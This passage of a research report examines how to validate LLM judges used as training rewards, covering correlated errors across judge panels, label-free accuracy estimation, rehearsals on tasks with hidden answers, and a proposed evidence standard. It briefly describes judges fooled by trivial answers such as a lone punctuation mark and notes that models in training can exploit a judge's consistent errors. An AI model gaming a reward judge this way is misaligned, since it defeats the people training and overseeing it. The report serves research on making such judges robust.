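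OpenAI's team also tested critiques on a task with an oracle. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide, without running the code, which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, and unit tests supplied the answer. Critiques from an early version of the critic didn't help them significantly. The team suspects the critics couldn't spot the bugs in solutions this difficult. A critic's success at finding planted bugs is therefore weak evidence that it will help people with problems near the limit of its ability.

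Some planted errors are obvious without any expertise. Gupta and Joshi describe judges that approve an answer consisting of a single punctuation mark or a stock opening such as "Thought Process:". In one study they review, Llama 3 70B approved such answers 81% of the time on average, and GPT-4o 15%. This test takes almost no effort, and a judge that fails it shouldn't be used as a training reward for any task.

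### Agreement among judges

Several judges who agree seem more convincing than one, but how much more depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Suppose each of $n$ judges makes errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $r$. The variance of their average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1+(n-1)r\big)$$

For independent judges, it would be $\sigma^2$ divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

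$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Every judge counts fully when $r$ is 0, and the whole panel counts as one judge when $r$ is 1. As the panel grows, $n_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/r$, so at a correlation of 0.44 no panel counts as more than 2.3 judges.

Kohli (2026) measured that correlation in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* by having nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench. The nine were equivalent to $9/(1+8 \times 0.44) = 1.99$ independent judges. Their majority verdict was right 92.7% of the time, while the best single judge was right 95.5%.

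Kohli also had the models decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and took the majority label from 100 people as correct. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. By Kohli's calculation, nine independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Using models from different companies didn't solve the problem, since each of the three most similar pairs combined models from two companies.

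Human panels seemed much more independent, with ten people equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges. But Kohli measured people's errors against the majority view of the same group. If most of the group shared a misconception, it would have counted as the right answer.

A panel can be worthwhile even when its effective size is small. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels product data for online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges. The panel was equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, but it outperformed every individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 between two prompts for models in the same family and at 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

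The strongest judges may be the least independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench 2. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, so the three counted as only 1.4 independent votes. Five small open models counted as 2.8 votes on the same pairs, but their majority was right only 71% of the time, compared with 93% for the three strong models. This effective number of votes measures how much each extra vote adds, and one panel can score higher on it than another while being much less accurate.

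A panel's effective size, calculated from its votes, can rise even as the panel gets worse. Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference labels on 20% of a set of answer pairs, choosing pairs where the judges most biased by position had already favored the rejected answer. The panel's effective size rose from 3.4 to 6.0, but its verdict was now wrong on 21% of the pairs with the strongest majorities.

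To calculate the correlation between judges' errors, researchers need to know when each judge is wrong. On a task with no oracle, that requires trusted labels, which the panel was supposed to replace. Hossain and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of these labels. Kohli's estimates stabilized at around 200 items.

Disagreement can be useful without labels, because two judges that give opposite verdicts can't both be right. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measured how improbable a second model rated each word of a first model's answer. On MMLU exam questions, the second model rated the words of a wrong answer as less probable than those of a right one about 73% of the time. The first model's own uncertainty was higher for the wrong answer only 59% of the time. This is an easy way to choose which answers a person should check,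 but it can't flag a mistake that both models would make.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Statisticians can sometimes estimate judges' accuracy from their verdicts alone by using latent class estimation, which treats each item's true label as a hidden variable. *AGORA* (2026) explains the version that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, in which each judge has a fixed probability of giving each rating to items with a given true label.

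Accept-or-reject verdicts from three judges are enough to work out each judge's accuracy without known answers, provided that every judge does better than chance and their errors are independent among answers with the same true label. The three verdicts can form eight patterns, whose shares must add up to 1, so the data provide seven independent numbers. These determine the seven unknowns: the share of answers that are truly good and, for each judge, the rates at which it accepts good answers and bad ones.

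The calculation is simplest when each judge is equally accurate on good and bad answers. Two judges with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the share of items on which they agree, $A_{12}$, satisfies

$$2A_{12} - 1 = (2a_1 - 1)(2a_2 - 1)$$

Combining the three agreement rates gives the first judge's accuracy:

$$a_1 = \frac12 + \frac12\sqrt{\frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1}}$$

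Suppose three judges agree pairwise on 74%, 66% and 62% of items. The formula gives accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, which are correct if the judges' errors are independent. Now suppose all three make the same mistake on a fifth of the items, perhaps because the wrong answer sounds convincing, and behave as before on the rest. Their agreement rates rise to about 79%, 73% and 70%, and the estimated accuracies rise too, even though every judge has become less accurate.

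| Judge | True accuracy, independent errors | Estimate | True accuracy, shared mistakes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 90% | 72% | 91% |
| Second | 80% | 80% | 64% | 85% |
| Third | 70% | 70% | 56% | 78% |

With seven numbers and seven unknowns, the general method has no information left to test whether the judges' errors are independent. Language models' errors probably aren't. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) points out that these models share training text, benchmarks, synthetic data and alignment methods, so their errors can depend on one another in many ways. Without independence, the verdicts can at best narrow the judges' accuracy to a range. Asking one model repeatedly is worse. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from the same model carried only as much information as between one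 and two independent ratings, and the standard method underestimated error rates. When Kohli used Dawid and Skene's method to combine nine judges' verdicts about pairs of sentences, accuracy was 70.7%, slightly below the 72.0% from a simple majority vote.

Ranking models is easier than measuring a judge's accuracy. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) prove in *LLMs Judging LLMs* that one imperfect judge can rank models correctly with pass-or-fail verdicts, as long as it does better than chance and has the same error rates for every model. Suppose a judge passes 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. A model with 60% good answers will get a pass rate of 60%, and one with 70% good answers will get 65%. The second model's pass rate is too low, but it still ranks first, as it should. If the judge instead passes 45% of the first model's bad answers, perhaps because it is biased toward that model's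 style, the first model gets 66% and the order reverses.

With three or more grades, even a judge that treats every model alike can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose all of one model's answers deserve a 2, while 55% of a second model's answers deserve a 1 and 45% deserve a 3, for an average of 1.9. A judge that grades 1s and 3s correctly but marks half of the 2s as 1s will give the first model an average of 1.5 and the second an average of 1.9.

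### Rehearsing on a task with hidden answers

A rehearsal tests the whole method on a task that has an oracle while treating it as one that doesn't. It works as follows:

1. Choose a task that resembles the intended one, and give its labels to someone outside the team.
2. Build the judge using only what would be available on the intended task. The team can't use the labels to choose prompts, settings or panel members, or to decide when to stop.
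3. Write down how accurate the judge should be, and what result would count as failure.
4. Open the labels once and publish the result.

This test is stricter than the weak-to-strong experiments, in which researchers and agents could consult the correct answers while choosing a method. The written prediction matters as much as the judge's accuracy. A team that predicts 90% accuracy and measures 70% has learned that it can't tell how good its judge is without labels, so it shouldn't trust its estimate on the intended task.

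Gorbett and Jana's study comes close to a rehearsal, because their method needs no labels and they used the correct answers only to score it. They tested two versions, one that measures how improbable the answer's words are under the second model and one that measures how uncertain that model's prediction is at each word. The first did better on MMLU and the second on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. A team without labels wouldn't have known which version to use, so a full rehearsal would have had to choose one beforehand.

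Hossain and colleagues tried to choose a voting rule for a panel of judges without using labels. Their program looked only at the judges' votes and, 85% of the time, correctly identified which of three patterns of shared error was present. But knowing the pattern often wasn't enough to pick the best rule. In 22 of 24 comparisons they had planned in advance, they couldn't show that the program came within half a percentage point of one that was told the true pattern. Rehearsals are useful partly because they can reveal disappointing results like these before anyone relies on the method.

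A method that works on tasks with known answers may not work on the intended task. Testing it on ten thousand mathematics problems gives a precise estimate of how well it works on mathematics, but provides only one observation of whether it works on a new subject. Even if a method succeeds on five subjects chosen at random, its success rate across all subjects could plausibly be as low as 55%. Subjects with oracles are not a random sample, either. Developers have trained current models heavily on mathematics and programming, so a judge may do better there than on a subject for which no one could compute a reward.

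### Waiting for outcomes

Some tasks without an oracle have results that can be observed later. A forecast comes true or doesn't, a patch stays in the project or causes a failure, and a patient recovers or gets worse. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that rewards become more vulnerable to shared errors and exploitation as they depend less on independent evidence. Observable results are one source of such evidence, since a persuasive judge can't change them.

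Outcomes can be missing for the cases that matter most. Fluri and colleagues mention models that predict whether a suspect will commit another crime. If a court jails the suspect, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right. Similarly, a company that publishes only the answers its judge approves will never learn how many good ones the judge rejected. Where it is safe, the company can release a small random sample of the rejected answers and track their outcomes.

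To find out whether a judge improves outcomes, researchers need to randomly assign each case to a process that uses the judge or one that doesn't. If the judge raises the success rate from 70% to 73%, a trial needs about 3,500 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. By the time the results arrive, developers may have replaced the judge or the model it evaluates.

The outcome must also be one people care about. Clicks are quick to count, but users may click on a misleading answer more often than on an honest one. For decisions such as releasing a dangerous AI system, waiting for the outcome is unacceptable.

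McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal test of CriticGPT would have been to train one coding model on labels from contractors who used the critic and another on labels from contractors who didn't, then compare the two models' code. This was too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model. They note that this assumption could fail if the critic removed some human biases but introduced consistent ones of its own.

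### A proposed standard of evidence

The following table lists the minimum evidence that would support each claim about a judge. The standard is this report's own proposal.

| Claim | Least evidence |
|---|---|
| The judge predicts the oracle | New oracle labels that nobody used to train the judge or choose its settings |
| The judge agrees with people on tasks with an oracle | Labels from those people on a random sample of the tasks, made without seeing the judge's or the oracle's verdicts |
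| The judge agrees with people on tasks without an oracle | The same kind of labels on a random sample of those tasks |
| Using the judge improves outcomes | A randomized comparison, with an outcome that doesn't depend on the judge or on the source of its training labels |

Evidence for one claim doesn't necessarily support the others. A judge that agrees with people can still be a poor training reward, and one that catches mistakes people miss can improve outcomes despite disagreeing with them. If nobody is qualified to label the new tasks, developers can't establish the third claim. They can rehearse on several other subjects and report the results, but they should describe any conclusion about the new tasks as an extrapolation.

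Consistency tests and planted errors can't establish any of the four claims by themselves, but they are cheap, and a judge that fails them badly isn't worth the cost of testing against human labels. Agreement among judges should count as evidence only after researchers have measured how often the judges make the same mistakes.

Each paper should also include three disclosures. The first is a label-provenance table, with a row for each point where labels or an oracle can enter a study. The table below shows how this would look for *SWE-RM*, which trained a judge of software patches, and *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, which compared models trained on AI labels with models trained on human labels.

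| Stage | *SWE-RM* | *RLAIF vs. RLHF* |
|---|---|---|
| Training labels | Unit tests | A language model for one version, people for the other |
| Choice of settings | Unit tests on the benchmark later used for the final test | Agreement with people's earlier choices, used to compare prompts |
| Final test labels | Unit tests | Human raters |
| Choice of tasks | Problems that had unit tests | Existing datasets in which people had compared answers |

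The table shows that no person judged a patch in the first study, while people judged the results of the second. Researchers can fill it in within a few minutes because they already know where their labels came from.

The second disclosure is the score from using the oracle directly, wherever one exists. *SWE-RM*, for example, also reports results for an agent trained with the tests alone, which show that the judge was a useful addition to the tests but a poor replacement for them. Without such a comparison, a paper can present a gain from the judge even if the oracle that trained it was already available and would have done better.

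The third is a statement of which tasks the claim covers, including whose answers the judge evaluated and which people it matched. For example, one could state that a judge agrees with maintainers of three named projects about patches from five named models. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows why the models should be named: a judge's error rates on one agent's work can't in general be applied to another's. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. A claim about next year's models would therefore need a new test.

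*LLJ Cards* has a broader purpose. Its 45 questions, on five cards, cover an evaluation's context, its criteria, how the researchers developed the judge, how the finished judge works, and how they evaluated it. Several cover matters the proposed standard leaves out, such as costs, effects on different populations, and whether anyone should measure the quality at all. The cards include questions about how researchers created their test set and whether they tested the judge's validity, but no separate question about who produced the labels at each stage. They also set no minimum evidence for a claim. Researchers could answer all 45 questions honestly and still conclude too much from an oracle score, so the two approaches work best together.

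### Does this ask more than human feedback has met?

Human feedback mostly didn't have to pass such tests, as someone who trains judges could object. Developers paid people for preferences, trained chatbots on them, and seldom checked whether the labelers were consistent or whether their choices led to better outcomes. It would also be unreasonable to reject a judge for disagreeing with one person if two people disagree with each other just as often.

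For claims about agreement, though, the standard requires no human work that could have been avoided. A judge meant to match certain people has to be compared with their verdicts, whether or not those people are right.

The claim about outcomes is different, and human feedback should be tested on it in the same way as the judge. A trial could train one model on the judge's labels and another on human labels, then measure what happens to the people who use each. If people fare better with the model trained on the judge's labels, the judge should replace the human labelers, even if it predicted their preferences poorly.

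Developers also have reason to test a judge more carefully than an individual labeler, because they can use a single judge for every label. Any consistent error it makes then appears throughout the data, and the model in training can learn to exploit it. A careless labeler affects only a small part of a dataset, and another labeler may make the opposite mistake. People can share errors too, but they are harder to query millions of times.

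Most claims are fairly inexpensive to support, because a few hundred human labels are often enough to estimate a judge's agreement with people. A team that can't afford those labels can still publish the first claim, that its judge predicts the oracle.
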